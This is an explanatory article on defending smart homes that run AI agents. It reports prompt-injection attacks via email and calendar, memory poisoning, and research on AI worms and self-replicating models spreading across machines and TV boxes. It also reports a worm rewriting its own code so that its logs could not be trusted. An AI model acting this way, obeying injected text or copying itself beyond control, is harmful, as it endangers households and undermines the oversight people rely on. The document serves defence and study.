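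6. **Decide how much to rebuild.** If the agent could only read text and use a few home controls, new start-up files and a memory that the family writes again may be enough. If it could run programs, or if a suspicious skill did, they should erase the Mac mini and reinstall everything. VirusTotal found a weather skill that tried to add an attacker's login key to the computer, which would have let the attacker return without using the agent at all.

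7. **Remove the original message and reconnect slowly.** The family deletes the email before the new agent can read it. They make the start-up files read-only and reinstall only the skills they need, from sources they have checked. The agent gets the lights back first. They could leave the door lock off its list for good.

The family loses some useful history when they rebuild, such as who likes which room warm. They may want to copy these notes from the old memory, but any of them could be false. Wang, Tu and colleagues point out that a planted preference is hard to detect because no outside record can confirm what somebody prefers. The family can at least reject any entry that concerns doors, money, passwords or where to send information, then add back what they still need in their own words.

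A careful recovery may still leave some questions open. The email of 12 November accounts for one line, but an earlier attack could have changed something before the oldest backup. Cancelling a token prevents further use but doesn't show whether somebody copied it or what they did with it. The attacker may also have learned when the house is empty, and the family can't undo that by reinstalling software. If a second agent in the home read messages from the first one after 12 November, it may have saved the same false delivery in its own memory, so the family has to check that agent as well.

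## Could AI malware spread from device to device?

AI malware has spread between machines in laboratories, but no published experiment has produced a model that copies itself across ordinary household devices without outside help. An attacker's text can already spread between machines without any new malware, for example when one agent's false note about a delivery ends up in the memory of an agent on another device.

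### Three things that can spread

| What spreads | Size | What it needs on the next machine | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected text | A few sentences | An agent that reads the text and acts on it | The owner of each agent |
| The files that define an agent | Tens of kilobytes | Agent software and access to a model provider | The model's provider, or the company that rents out the machine |
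| A complete model | From under a gigabyte to hundreds of gigabytes | A way in, enough memory and enough processing power | The owner of each infected machine |

Injected text can only spread where agents read it. Zha and Wang passed it through chains of three agents. Other researchers built RAGworm, a prompt that AI email assistants copied into the messages they sent, which other assistants then read. Such a prompt can't infect a smart bulb, but an infected agent may be able to control the bulb.

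**An agent's files** are the start-up instructions and memories described in the previous section. Anyone who copies them to a rented server and starts OpenClaw there has a second agent with the same instructions. An agent with the right passwords could do this itself, and the upload would take about a second. But the model still runs at a provider, so each copy needs a working account that somebody pays for. The provider can close the account, although the agent might then switch to another provider.

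**A complete model** can run without a provider. Its parameters, or weights, are stored in files that a program can copy like any others. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, but anyone can download and run an "open-weight" model.

In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills an AI agent would need to spread by itself: obtaining money and computers, stealing model weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. They found that five leading models were not yet a credible threat, though the models succeeded at many of the separate tasks and were improving quickly. Since then, several groups have tried to combine these steps.

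### A worm that works out its own attacks

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The WannaCry worm of 2017 relied on a single flaw, so a computer with the right patch was safe from it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses a language model to decide how to attack each machine (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026).

Researchers released an AI worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that represented a company's servers, workstations and IoT devices. They had planted at least one weakness in every machine, either a published software flaw or a common mistake such as a default password. The worm was given no information about these weaknesses in advance. It used an open-weight model from 2025, without extra training, and ran without human help after the start. The researchers repeated the experiment for a total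 of 15 runs, each lasting seven days.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper reports that it took over 73.8% of the network, but that figure seems to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 weaknesses instead of the 33 machines.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most failed because the model wrote faulty code, even when it had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable method. The worm still spread as far as it did because each new copy began attacking on its own, and where one copy had failed, another tried a different approach.

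The AI worm spread more slowly than older worms. Guan and colleagues explain that it took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. The delay gives defenders time to react, though the researchers expect it to shrink as hardware and models improve.

Patches still protected individual machines, since every flaw the worm used was publicly known. But a single patch couldn't stop the whole worm, as it could with WannaCry, because the worm would look for another weakness. The worm could also exploit flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended. The researchers set up three machines with such flaws, disclosed in April and May 2026, and supplied the public information about them. The worm took control in 41 of 67 attempts.

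Much of the worm's ability came from ordinary code that the researchers wrote around the model. This code divided each attack into phases, supplied relevant technical information and made the model give up on methods that kept failing. The model was also bad at installing new copies of the worm, so the researchers gave it ready-made tools, with which it succeeded on 88% of the machines it controlled. A criminal group could write such code too, and it would then need a less capable model than tests of models on their own suggest.

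### Why weak devices borrowed computing power

A camera or thermostat has far too little memory to run the model that Guan and colleagues used, which needs a data-centre graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. On weak machines, the worm therefore installed only a small program that sent requests to infected machines with graphics processors, which sent back instructions. A weak device could then help attack its neighbours without running a model.

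Five of the 33 machines served as stronger hosts. If one became unavailable, the worm redirected questions to another, so defenders had no central server to shut down.

The main experiment didn't fully test this arrangement. The researchers ran the worm's model on a shared pool of graphics processors so that they could run several copies of the network at once. When the worm captured a stronger machine, it launched more copies of itself but didn't have to install the model there. In a separate test with real graphics processors, it completed the installation in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The shared pool probably didn't raise the number of infections, since the worm could always fall back on an earlier host. However, a worm that started with a single strong machine might have spread more slowly.

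Few homes have a machine with an 80 GB graphics processor. The newsletter Import AI (October 2025) quoted a developer who had built malware with its own, much smaller model. He thought the technique was limited to high-end workstations, such as his gaming desktop, and a new class of PC with AI hardware. Such machines are becoming more common, and people who want a private home agent have a reason to buy one. Malware that reached that computer could use its processor and perhaps a model already running on it. In a home with only lamps, locks and a small hub, the malware would need to use a model hosted elsewhere, and blocking unnecessary outgoing connections could cut off its access.

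### How easy was the network to infect?

The test network had no antivirus software and no active firewall, and every machine could contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this layout a worst case and expect that even a basic division of the network would limit the worm considerably. A production network would also contain many machines without a weakness the worm could exploit, so the 62% figure is weak evidence of how many machines it would infect elsewhere.

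A home network is similar in that its devices can usually all reach one another and devices such as thermostats don't typically run antivirus software. But most homes don't have a weakness in every device.

The researchers also chose not to let the worm hide. It left traces that a monitoring program could look for, such as repeated use of the same stolen logins across machines. For this reason, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. The paper also notes that isolating machines, cancelling credentials and installing patches still interrupt the worm's spread.

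The worm sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, without being told to, so the researchers didn't trust its logs. They counted a machine as infected only after a separate program had inspected it, and they kept the containment barriers outside the virtual machines, where the worm couldn't change them. Someone investigating a compromised home agent can't trust the agent's own records either.

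### Palisade's copies in four countries

Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published its own replication tests in May 2026. Its agents had to break into a remote computer and leave a working AI agent there. Leading models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% in a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

The 81% figure is for Claude Opus 4.6, which had no access to its own weights and so installed an open-weight model on the captured computer instead of copying itself. Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, did copy itself, with a success rate of 33%. In one run it spread from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country and taking about 50 minutes per successful jump.

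Critics say the targets were too easy. Live in the Future, a small website, points out that the agents had explicit instructions to replicate, that nobody reviewed their commands and that every target had a graphics processor able to run a model. The targets also ran web applications with flaws that a competent administrator would have patched. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reports a similar objection from security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who adds that malware has copied itself for decades.

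O'Reilly is right about the history, but older worms copied a fixed program, while each copy of these agents could work out a new attack. The agents also had to find the flaws themselves. Hardware is the bigger limitation for a smart home, because Palisade's rates apply to computers with both an unpatched flaw and a powerful graphics processor, and hardly any household devices have such a processor.

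### A language model on 15 TV boxes

Cheap TV boxes, by contrast, are often easy to break into but have little memory. Criminals keep breaking into them, and *Greedyrat Turns Android TV Boxes Into a Money-Printing Cloud Phone Farm* (Alex.Turing, 2026) described another botnet of them on 30 November. In October, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, examined whether AI malware could use such devices despite their limited memory.

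Fifteen unbranded boxes, each costing about $55 and with 4 GB of memory, ran a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters. The model was too large for any single box, so each one held a small part of it and passed its results to the next over a local network. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second.

At that speed, a 100-token command takes more than four minutes to write, and a full day yields about 34,000 tokens. If an attack on one new device takes 300 requests with 200-token answers, writing those answers would take nearly two days, not counting the time the boxes need to read the input.

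A smaller model is much faster. The one-billion-parameter model that Saxton tested wrote about 13 tokens per second on a single home board with 4 GB of memory, about 33 times as fast as the TV boxes, but it failed his garage-light test. He couldn't try the four-billion-parameter version because it needed about 3.6 GB of memory and the board had only 3 GB free. Cheap devices can therefore run a weak model quickly, or work together to run a better one very slowly.

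华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, says that people, not malware, divided the model among the boxes. Malware would rarely find 15 such boxes in one home, so it would have to connect boxes in different homes. Those boxes go offline when their owners switch them off. If each box were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 would be available at once only 46% of the time. The malware would therefore need spare boxes holding the same parts of the model.

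The news report repeats an estimate that 2 million boxes, about the size of the Kimwolf botnet, could run 133,000 copies of the model. The report gives their combined speed as 80,000 tokens per second, but 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens per second each would produce about 52,000. Both totals assume that every box takes part all the time.

### Installing a model on unfamiliar devices

Malware that carries a model also has to get the model running on unfamiliar hardware. Zhou and Freeman had Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, try to install another model of similar size, Llama 3.1-8B, rather than itself. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including a Mac, a small Jetson computer board and a PC with a gaming graphics card.

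This ability could distinguish AI malware from ordinary IoT malware, whose developers must prepare for each kind of device in advance. The models could also improve with practice. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation. When they left notes for later copies, the rate rose to as much as 84%. The weights stayed the same, so the improvement came from the notes.

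### The test with eight emulated devices

Zhou and Freeman also tested the whole sequence on a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They isolated the network with a firewall and put a worm on one machine. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and get a model running on each.

GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence. Those with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps separately but made mistakes when combining them.

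Two conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The devices had an open debug port that required no login, so Zhou and Freeman describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2, which directed the attack, also ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. The worm left a much smaller model, with eight billion parameters, on the devices, so the spread still depended on a central machine that somebody could have switched off.

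The smaller models' failure seems to conflict with Palisade's result, since Qwen 3.6-27B also has fewer than 30 billion parameters and did copy itself. The most likely explanation is that Palisade's targets had graphics processors, which make it fairly easy to run a model, while Zhou and Freeman's targets imitated cheap Android devices.

### Did anything really replicate itself?

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system and head of the software company CIQ, wrote that the Anthropic experiments showed no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He noted that the researchers' own software started the AI programs, that the programs had instructions to spread and that the researchers had deliberately left out the login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating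 AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw the study more favourably, as a reminder to watch for when models gain such abilities.

Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, because neither model copied itself. GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model, and Qwen3.5-9B installed a different one. Zhou and Freeman agree that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and in their title they claim only that models "may be capable" of replicating.

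His point about hacking is weaker for TV boxes. The worm didn't have to break in, but in most cases neither did Kimwolf's operators, who used the same kind of debug connection. Many cheap boxes leave that connection open to anyone. The test's open port was therefore realistic for the cheapest boxes, but not for devices that require a login. A home where every device requires one is much safer than the test suggests.

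The objection about agency matters to people who worry that an AI system might decide to spread without being told to, which none of these experiments shows. But it makes little difference to a household whether malware spreads by its own decision or on a criminal's instructions, and a criminal would give much the same instructions as the researchers did.

The experiments cover most of the steps separately, but nobody has yet combined a break-in, a self-copying model and cheap devices in one test. Guan and colleagues' worm broke into machines with real types of flaws, but it needed data-centre processors. Palisade's Qwen copied its own weights, again between machines with graphics processors. Zhou and Freeman used cheap hardware or imitations of it, but the devices had an open port, and in the full sequence a model directed the worm from outside. The smaller models' failures suggest that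 the steps might be harder to combine than to perform separately.

### What the end-of-2026 forecast assumes

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance on their simplified tests by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. They call the date a rough estimate, and it depends on small models continuing to improve at their historical rate.

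With less than four weeks left in the year, no small model seems to have completed the sequence in a published test. Even if one does, it will have had an open port to use, and "small" here means up to 30 billion parameters. A model near that limit won't fit on a TV box with 4 GB of memory, so it would have to run across many boxes at less than one token per second or run on a stronger computer.

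The date could also be too late, because the forecast is based on how quickly models improve. Guan and colleagues got much more out of an existing model by writing better code around it. Somebody could do the same for the cheap-device task without waiting for a new model.

### How fast could such a worm grow?

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on cheap devices to have a doubling time of days. The following example assumes three days and a start of 100 infected devices. If there are plenty of vulnerable devices left, the number infected after *t* days is

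N(t) = 100 × e^((b − d) × t)

where *b* is the number of new infections that each infected device causes per day, and *d* is the daily rate at which infected devices drop out, for example because their owners unplug them. A doubling time of three days without losses means that *b* is about 0.23, or one new infection per device every four days or so. If half the vulnerable devices get a patch that really keeps the worm out, half of its attacks fail and *b* falls by half.

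| Situation | After 15 days | After 30 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patching, no losses | 3,200 | 102,400 | 3.3 million |
| Losses of 10% a day | 710 | 5,100 | 36,000 |
| Half of the devices patched | 570 | 3,200 | 18,000 |
| Half patched, and losses of 10% a day | 130 | 160 | 200 |
| Three-quarters patched, and losses of 10% a day | 53 | 28 | 15 |

Neither measure stops the worm by itself in this example, but together they almost do. With losses of 10% a day, the number of infected devices starts to fall once about 57% of vulnerable devices are patched. A slower worm would be much easier to stop. If the doubling time were six days instead of three, patching 13% would be enough. With a three-day doubling time, a worm would take about 19 days to grow as much as Mirai did in its first 20 hours.

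The effect of patching is easier to overestimate when a worm can adapt, because a device patched against one flaw may still have a default password that the worm could try next. In the table, a device counts as patched only if the worm can find no other way in.

The first row is probably too high, because steady doubling requires every new copy to find fresh targets as easily as the first copy did. Even in a network full of vulnerable machines, the worm that Guan and colleagues tested grew roughly linearly at first and then slowed as only the difficult machines remained. In homes, the spread would also depend on how easily an infected box could reach boxes behind other people's routers, which neither research group tested.

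Many cheap boxes may never receive a patch. Without patches, the number of infected devices in the example would fall only if more than 23% of them stopped being infected each day, which means the average infection would last about four days at most. As with Mirai, restarting a box would help only briefly if its debug port stayed open.

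## Which defences work, and how would they fit together in one home?

The defence with the best test results is a fixed policy check, ordinary code that decides whether each of the agent's commands may reach a device. It enforces only the rules somebody has written, so a deceived agent can still do anything those rules allow. A home therefore also needs a person to approve the few commands that could do serious harm, and limits that work without the agent, such as a boiler's temperature cut-out. Separate networks and broker passwords mainly stop other machines from bypassing the check.

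### Separating devices on the network

Most home routers can run a second Wi-Fi network for guests. If the TV box and the robot vacuum join that network, the router can block their connections to the hub and the agent's computer. An infected TV box then can't reach the hub's login page or try passwords on the broker.

*Dissecting IoT Device Provisioning Process* (2023) describes a test of this idea using a router that gave each device or group of devices its own Wi-Fi name. Every device completed its set-up, because set-up works under any Wi-Fi name as long as the device can reach its maker's servers.

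Putting devices on a second network can make them harder to use. Phones and hubs find many devices by sending a message to everything on the same network, and routers normally don't pass those messages on to a second one, so a speaker may disappear from the phone's app. *IDIoT* (2017) suggests a compromise in which the router lets a device contact only certain others, but somebody has to set up and maintain these exceptions. A survey, *Risk and Threat Mitigation Techniques in Internet of Things (IoT) Environments* (2023), lists this manual, expert work as one reason few IoT networks use separation. A family can avoid most of the work by moving only the devices they trust least.

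### Manufacturer usage descriptions

A router can also restrict where each device may connect. The simplest rule is to block all internet access, but *Closing the Blinds* (2017) reports that every commercial device tested lost some or all of its functions when blocked. Two smart plugs still responded to their button and to a phone on the same network. Newer devices may work better offline, and an owner can test one by blocking it for a day.

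A narrower rule would let the device reach only the servers it needs. Owners rarely know which servers those are, but manufacturers do. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, set out a standard for publishing this information, also called RFC 8520 or MUD:

1. When a device joins the network, it sends the router a web address.
2. A program called the MUD manager, which can run on the router, downloads a file from that address and checks the manufacturer's signature.
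3. The file lists the connections the device needs. A light bulb might need only one server, which relays commands from a phone app.
4. The manager turns the list into rules, and the router blocks everything else.

The file can also name a role, such as the device's controller, and let the owner choose which machine fills it. A Wi-Fi lock could then accept connections from the hub but not from the agent's computer.

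The standard isn't meant for general-purpose computers or for devices that contact many different places. That rules out the agent's own machine and probably the TV box, which runs whatever apps people install. It also wouldn't have fixed the flaw in Shark's vacuums, because the malicious commands would have come through the cloud service that the vacuums need. But it might have stopped an intruder who had taken over a vacuum from attacking other devices in the house.

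Lotto, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2026) explain in *FIDEM* that a compromised device can get around MUD's limits by sending the address of a different product's file, one that permits more connections. The signature check succeeds because the file is genuine. The standard includes a certificate-based method that would prevent this, but they know of no available software that supports it. Their solution has the device prove that it holds a secret key, which adds about 5 milliseconds when it joins the network.

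Few households can rely on MUD yet because of open problems in management, security and implementation, which Lotto and colleagues list. If a manufacturer provides no MUD file, someone else can write one. The US standards agency NIST describes how to record a device's traffic for this purpose in *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of IoT Devices* (2025). The device has to be uncompromised during the recording, or the file will list the attacker's server as an allowed destination.

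### Logins and signatures at the broker

In the test home with three agents, the broker accepted forged commands because it never checked who sent them. The remedy is to give each program its own login and a list of topics it may use. The broker then identifies the sender by its login, whatever name the message contains, and a hall sensor can publish temperatures but not unlock commands.

The same research group later tried this with a different broker, NATS (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*). Each agent could publish requests only under its own name. The broker rejected all four attempts to publish elsewhere, and a message that falsely named the main agent as its sender also failed.

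A signature lets the receiver detect any change made to a message after it leaves the sender. The sender's software computes the signature from the message and a secret key. An attacker can still record a signed unlock command and send it again, so each message also needs an expiry time or a number that the receiver accepts only once. Signing takes little computation. Most of the work is in issuing the keys, storing them safely and replacing them when a device leaves the house.

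None of this helps when the agent acts on a deceptive email, because the agent sends the command under its own login, with a correct signature and a number that hasn't been used before.

### HearthNet and permission that expires

An honest agent can also send a correctly signed command that is out of date. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for this problem and run on real devices. A main agent takes the owner's requests through Telegram. One manager agent controls devices through Home Assistant, and another operates manufacturers' apps on a phone. A fourth agent, the "librarian", keeps a version-controlled record of events in the home and has no access to the devices.

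Before a manager changes anything, the main agent must issue a lease, a short-lived permission. The lease specifies the manager, the device, the action, the permitted range of values, an expiry time and the version of the shared record used to make the decision. The software that passes commands to the device rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired, too narrow to cover it or tied to an old version of the record.

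Suppose a manager gets a lease to turn on a heater but crashes before using it. While it restarts, everyone goes out, and the librarian records the change. When the manager retries the old command, the version no longer matches, so the manager has to read the new record and request another lease.

In live tests, HearthNet rejected all five outdated commands and all five expired or invalid leases, without rejecting a valid command. It resolved all five conflicts between requests, and the librarian recorded all 153 events. One of five coordinated tasks failed because the phone agent tapped the wrong icon. Checking a lease took less than a hundredth of a millisecond, while a whole request took about eight seconds, nearly all of it spent waiting for the models.

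Five trials are too few to estimate a failure rate, although code that compares two version numbers should give the same answer every time. The home had about ten devices. Zhan and colleagues name only lights, speakers, a camera and a television, so the leases never protected a lock or a heater. They also assumed that agents might crash but would not turn hostile, and did not consider compromised agents or replayed messages. The main agent, which issues the leases, is a language model that reads messages, so anyone who deceives it can get a valid lease.

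### A fixed check between the model and the device

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* adds a program called Edge SkillGuard, which compares each command with the state of the home. It lets an agent unlock the front door only under these conditions:

- The main agent has issued this agent a lease for this door, and the lease matches the current version of the home's record.
- A phone, a camera or a button has detected a resident.
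- That reading is less than 30 seconds old.
- The home is not in holiday or lockdown mode.

If any of this information is missing or in the wrong form, the program rejects the request. It never reads the request's free text, so a claim such as "the resident is home" has no effect.

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the same job. They gave four open-weight models control of a simulated lock, running two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Another agent then asked the models to unlock the door, sometimes when the state of the home meant it should stay locked.

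| What guarded the lock | Forbidden requests that unlocked the door | Permitted requests that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with no rule | 87% | 1% |
| The model, told to confirm first that the resident is home | 91% | 4% |
| The model, with all the conditions in writing | 25% | 17% |
| A second model that only checks requests | 18% | 9% |
| Edge SkillGuard | 0% | 0% |

With no rule, Mistral Small checked the home's state and then did nothing in 58 of 60 cases. But when the other agent falsely claimed to have permission, the model unlocked the door in 53 of 60. Even models given the full written conditions wrongly unlocked the door 183 times, and in 177 of those cases they had already read the information that should have stopped them.

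Some of the violations were trivial, such as "Phone" with a capital letter or a reading one second too old, so the 25% figure somewhat overstates the danger. But the models also accepted 14% of plainly wrong values. These models were compressed versions suited to local hardware, and the best cloud models might do better.

In another test with five sets of rules, for doors, a siren and a camera, Edge SkillGuard stopped all 682 forbidden requests and passed all 150 permitted ones, taking about a millisecond for each. The researchers generated the forbidden requests from the rules, so the result shows that the code follows its rules, but not that the rules cover everything. The test used no real devices. When the researchers removed the two conditions about a resident's presence, all 24 requests with an old or missing reading got through.

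Even complete rules fail if someone fakes the evidence they rely on, for example by holding a stolen phone near the door, or if an attacker controls the main agent. Control of the main agent is a serious problem in a home with only one agent, because the same program would read the email and issue the permissions. In such a home, permission to unlock the door has to come from a person.

The models were much better at writing rules than at applying them. Given the conditions in plain words, they produced correct machine-readable rules in 28 of 30 attempts and corrected the other two after one error message. When asked, they also wrote changes that weakened the rules. Ordinary code caught all 12 of those changes and would not have applied them without the owner's approval. An owner who can't program could therefore have a model draft the rules, then read them before switching them on.

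### What do such checks cost in useful work?

Researchers have tested similar checks more widely on agents that handle email, files and payments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write rules for each task based on the user's request, and ordinary code enforces them on every tool call. The model can propose changes to the rules as the agent learns more. Changes that narrow the agent's permissions take effect at once, but those that widen them need approval. CaMeL goes further by turning the request into a small program and tracking where each piece of data came from, so that outside text can't add a step.

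*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes another system of fixed rules and tests it under the harsh assumption that part of the agent always obeys the attacker. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) combined two layers of defence on a real OpenClaw agent that had test accounts for email and chat. One layer looks for suspicious phrases, and the other allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person.

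Filters work on the text alone. *AutoDojo* (2026) includes a test of one called PIGuard, which tries to detect injected instructions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, on the AgentDojo test | 39.9%, then 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, on the ASB test | 70.3%, then 3.9% | Little change |
| PIGuard (*AutoDojo*) | Under 10%, then 0%; 8.2% when the attacks adapted | Usefulness fell from 89.5% to 54.4% |
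| Two layers (Zhao and colleagues) | 27.2%, then 0% | Interrupted 9 of 899 normal tool calls |
| Fixed rules (*Language-Based Agent Control*) | Resisted 425 attacks without, 735 with | Tasks completed under attack fell from 523 to 351 |

The tests differ too much to rank the defences. Shi and colleagues point out that CaMeL requires changes inside the agent and affects its usefulness. CaMeL also needs the format of each tool's answer before it runs the tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL agents needed written descriptions of these formats to be reasonably useful, and describes writing them as a modest job, done once for each set of tools. This should be easier for a hub with a fixed list of devices than for the open web.

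PIGuard reduced the agent's usefulness by more than a third and still let adapted attacks through. These two failures are the main argument for checking what the agent does instead of judging what it reads. A fixed check can also help with ordinary work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that blocking a forbidden change sometimes saved a task the agent would otherwise have irreversibly ruined.

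Zhao and colleagues say the zero in the two-layer test doesn't show general protection. They wrote seven of the rules for the wallets, firewall and mailboxes that their attacks targeted. They also counted an attack as stopped when the software sent it to a person, which assumes that the person would refuse. Without the defence, attack messages from a stranger in a group chat succeeded in all 15 cases on all five models tested. OpenClaw passed those messages to the model in the same form as the owner's, so even a better model could not have told them apart. This matters for families that share a group chat with their agent.

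Owners can also reduce the risk by making specific requests, such as "set the heating to 20" rather than "do whatever the plumber's email asks". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% when the user specified everything.

All these rates may be too optimistic for homes. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) sorts attacks by nine properties and finds that most test suites contain visible, one-piece instructions that take effect immediately and don't change the agent's memory. The calendar attack on Gemini doesn't fit that pattern, because it took effect only after the owner said "thanks".

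### A gateway that rejected nearly every plan

Some researchers want agents to run the network defences too. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had language models choose protections for an IoT gateway, such as separating devices or blocking certain addresses. Fixed code accepted a plan only if the protections were compatible, in a workable order and within the gateway's computing limits. The researchers tested the system on ten Raspberry Pi computers using recorded attack traffic.

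The code rejected 496 of 500 plans in one run and 995 of 1,000 in another. Each time, the gateway fell back on a simple default, such as limiting the rate of traffic. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret the rejections as proof that the safety boundary works. It did stop bad plans from taking effect, but a gateway with only the default rule and no models would have behaved nearly the same. The paper's listed reasons cover only 22 of the 496 rejections, so it is hard to tell whether the plans were dangerous or just badly formed. Each decision also took about 22 seconds, which is too slow to stop an unlock command from reaching a door. For now, fixed rules are a better choice for a home router than plans generated by models.

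### Asking a person first

Asking a person to confirm a command can catch one that passes every rule but that nobody wanted, provided the person reads the request. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warns that prompts people passively click through may create only the illusion of oversight.

Approval prompts are more useful when they are rare. Suppose a household gives its agent 40 commands a day. If each one needs approval, the family will see 14,600 prompts a year, almost all for things they have just asked for, and will soon approve them without looking. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the software interrupted 1% of normal calls, which for this family would mean about three prompts a week. Fixed rules make this lower rate possible because they settle the clear cases without asking anyone.

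Much of Progent's protection comes from its rules, and only 6% of the changes to them needed approval. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the researchers simulated a user who approved everything, compared with 39.9% without Progent. None succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but that reviewer was taking part in a security test and probably paid more attention than a parent cooking dinner would.

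A prompt can also mislead someone who does read it, as in the second attack on Gemini, where the owner said yes to what seemed a harmless question. The hub should therefore write the prompt from the command itself, for example "Unlock front door now?", and leave out the agent's explanation. The prompt should appear in an app that the agent can't operate, and for a lock, the owner should have to enter a PIN in that app.

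### Physical limits and a protected log

A physical limit works whatever the software does. A boiler's cut-out stops it from overheating, a wall switch still turns on the light, and a cover over a camera's lens blocks the picture even if an attacker controls the camera.

However, these physical limits are crude. A cut-out protects the boiler but doesn't prevent the house from staying at 26 degrees all week. A door chain helps only while somebody is at home, and it can delay an escape or keep rescuers out. Physical limits are best for preventing the worst outcomes, while the policy check handles actions within those limits.

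A log lets the owner find out what happened, though it can't prevent anything. The program that checks commands should record every command, including those it refuses, and store the log where the agent has no permission to write. HearthNet's librarian comes close to this, since it receives copies of the messages and can't control devices. But it is also a language model, and text in those messages might mislead it. Ordinary code that copies each message is safer. The log also reveals when people come and go, so the agent shouldn't be able to read all of it.

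### One home, worked through

An example home has smart lights, a front-door lock, a boiler and a camera in the hall. The family's agent runs on a Mac mini and reads email. Home Assistant runs on a separate small computer and controls the devices over local connections instead of through the manufacturers' cloud services.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that an agent shouldn't combine private data, content from strangers and the ability to send information out. This advice is about data theft. In a home, an agent that can't send anything may still open a door, so reading strangers' messages and controlling devices are already a dangerous combination. The family wants both, because the agent adjusts the heating when a meeting moves. They therefore limit each side:

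1. They put the TV box and the vacuum on the guest network. The router lets the Mac mini reach only the hub's computer, the model's provider, the mail service and the family's chat app.
2. They write a small program on the hub's computer that checks commands. It holds the Home Assistant token. The agent has a login for this program only, so running its own code on the Mac mini won't get it past the check.
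3. They create a separate mailbox for the agent and forward only appointments and delivery notices to it. Password-reset links stay in their normal mail, where the agent can't find them.
4. They keep the log on the hub's computer and copy it each night to a drive that the Mac mini can't reach.

In the table, "fully hijacked" means the attacker controls everything on the Mac mini, while the hub and router still work as intended.

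| Device or account | What the agent may do | What needs a person | Independent limit | Worst remaining outcome if the agent is fully hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | Switch and dim them | Nothing | Wall switches | Someone falls on dark stairs |
| Front-door lock | Lock it and see whether it is locked | Unlocking, with a PIN in the hub's app | A key outside and a handle inside | The agent locks out someone without a key, or a false message persuades a resident to unlock |
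| Boiler | Set 17 to 21 degrees, at most twice an hour | Any other temperature | The boiler's cut-out and the thermostat's frost protection | High bills, or a house at 17 degrees that harms a baby or a frail person |
| Hall camera | Start a recording | Viewing, stopping or deleting, in the hub's app | A lens cover while the family is home | Unwanted recordings fill the storage and replace older ones |
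| Email | Read the separate mailbox | Sending a reply | Read-only access, set at the mail service | The attacker copies the messages, and the agent gives the family false summaries |

Now a stranger's email gets through the forwarding filter by imitating a delivery notice. It contains a hidden instruction to unlock the front door at eleven. The agent is deceived and sends the command, but the program blocks and logs it because no rule allows it. The agent then writes in the family chat that a courier is waiting and asks someone to open the door.

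At this point, the outcome depends on the father, who is at work. The hub hasn't sent him an unlock request, because the agent isn't allowed to start one. To unlock the door, he has to open the hub's app himself, choose the door and enter the PIN. He could also look through the camera or call a neighbour. If he believes the message and unlocks the door, the stranger will get in even though every technical defence worked correctly. The family can reduce this risk with a household rule that nobody unlocks the door because of a message from the agent.

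This layout still lets the agent control the heating without a confirmation prompt. When someone asks it to warm the house before they get home, it reads the calendar and sets the heating to 20 degrees for a quarter past five. A false calendar invitation could make it choose the wrong hour, but not a temperature outside the allowed range. The family capped that range at 21 degrees because a rule on their hub opens a window at 26.

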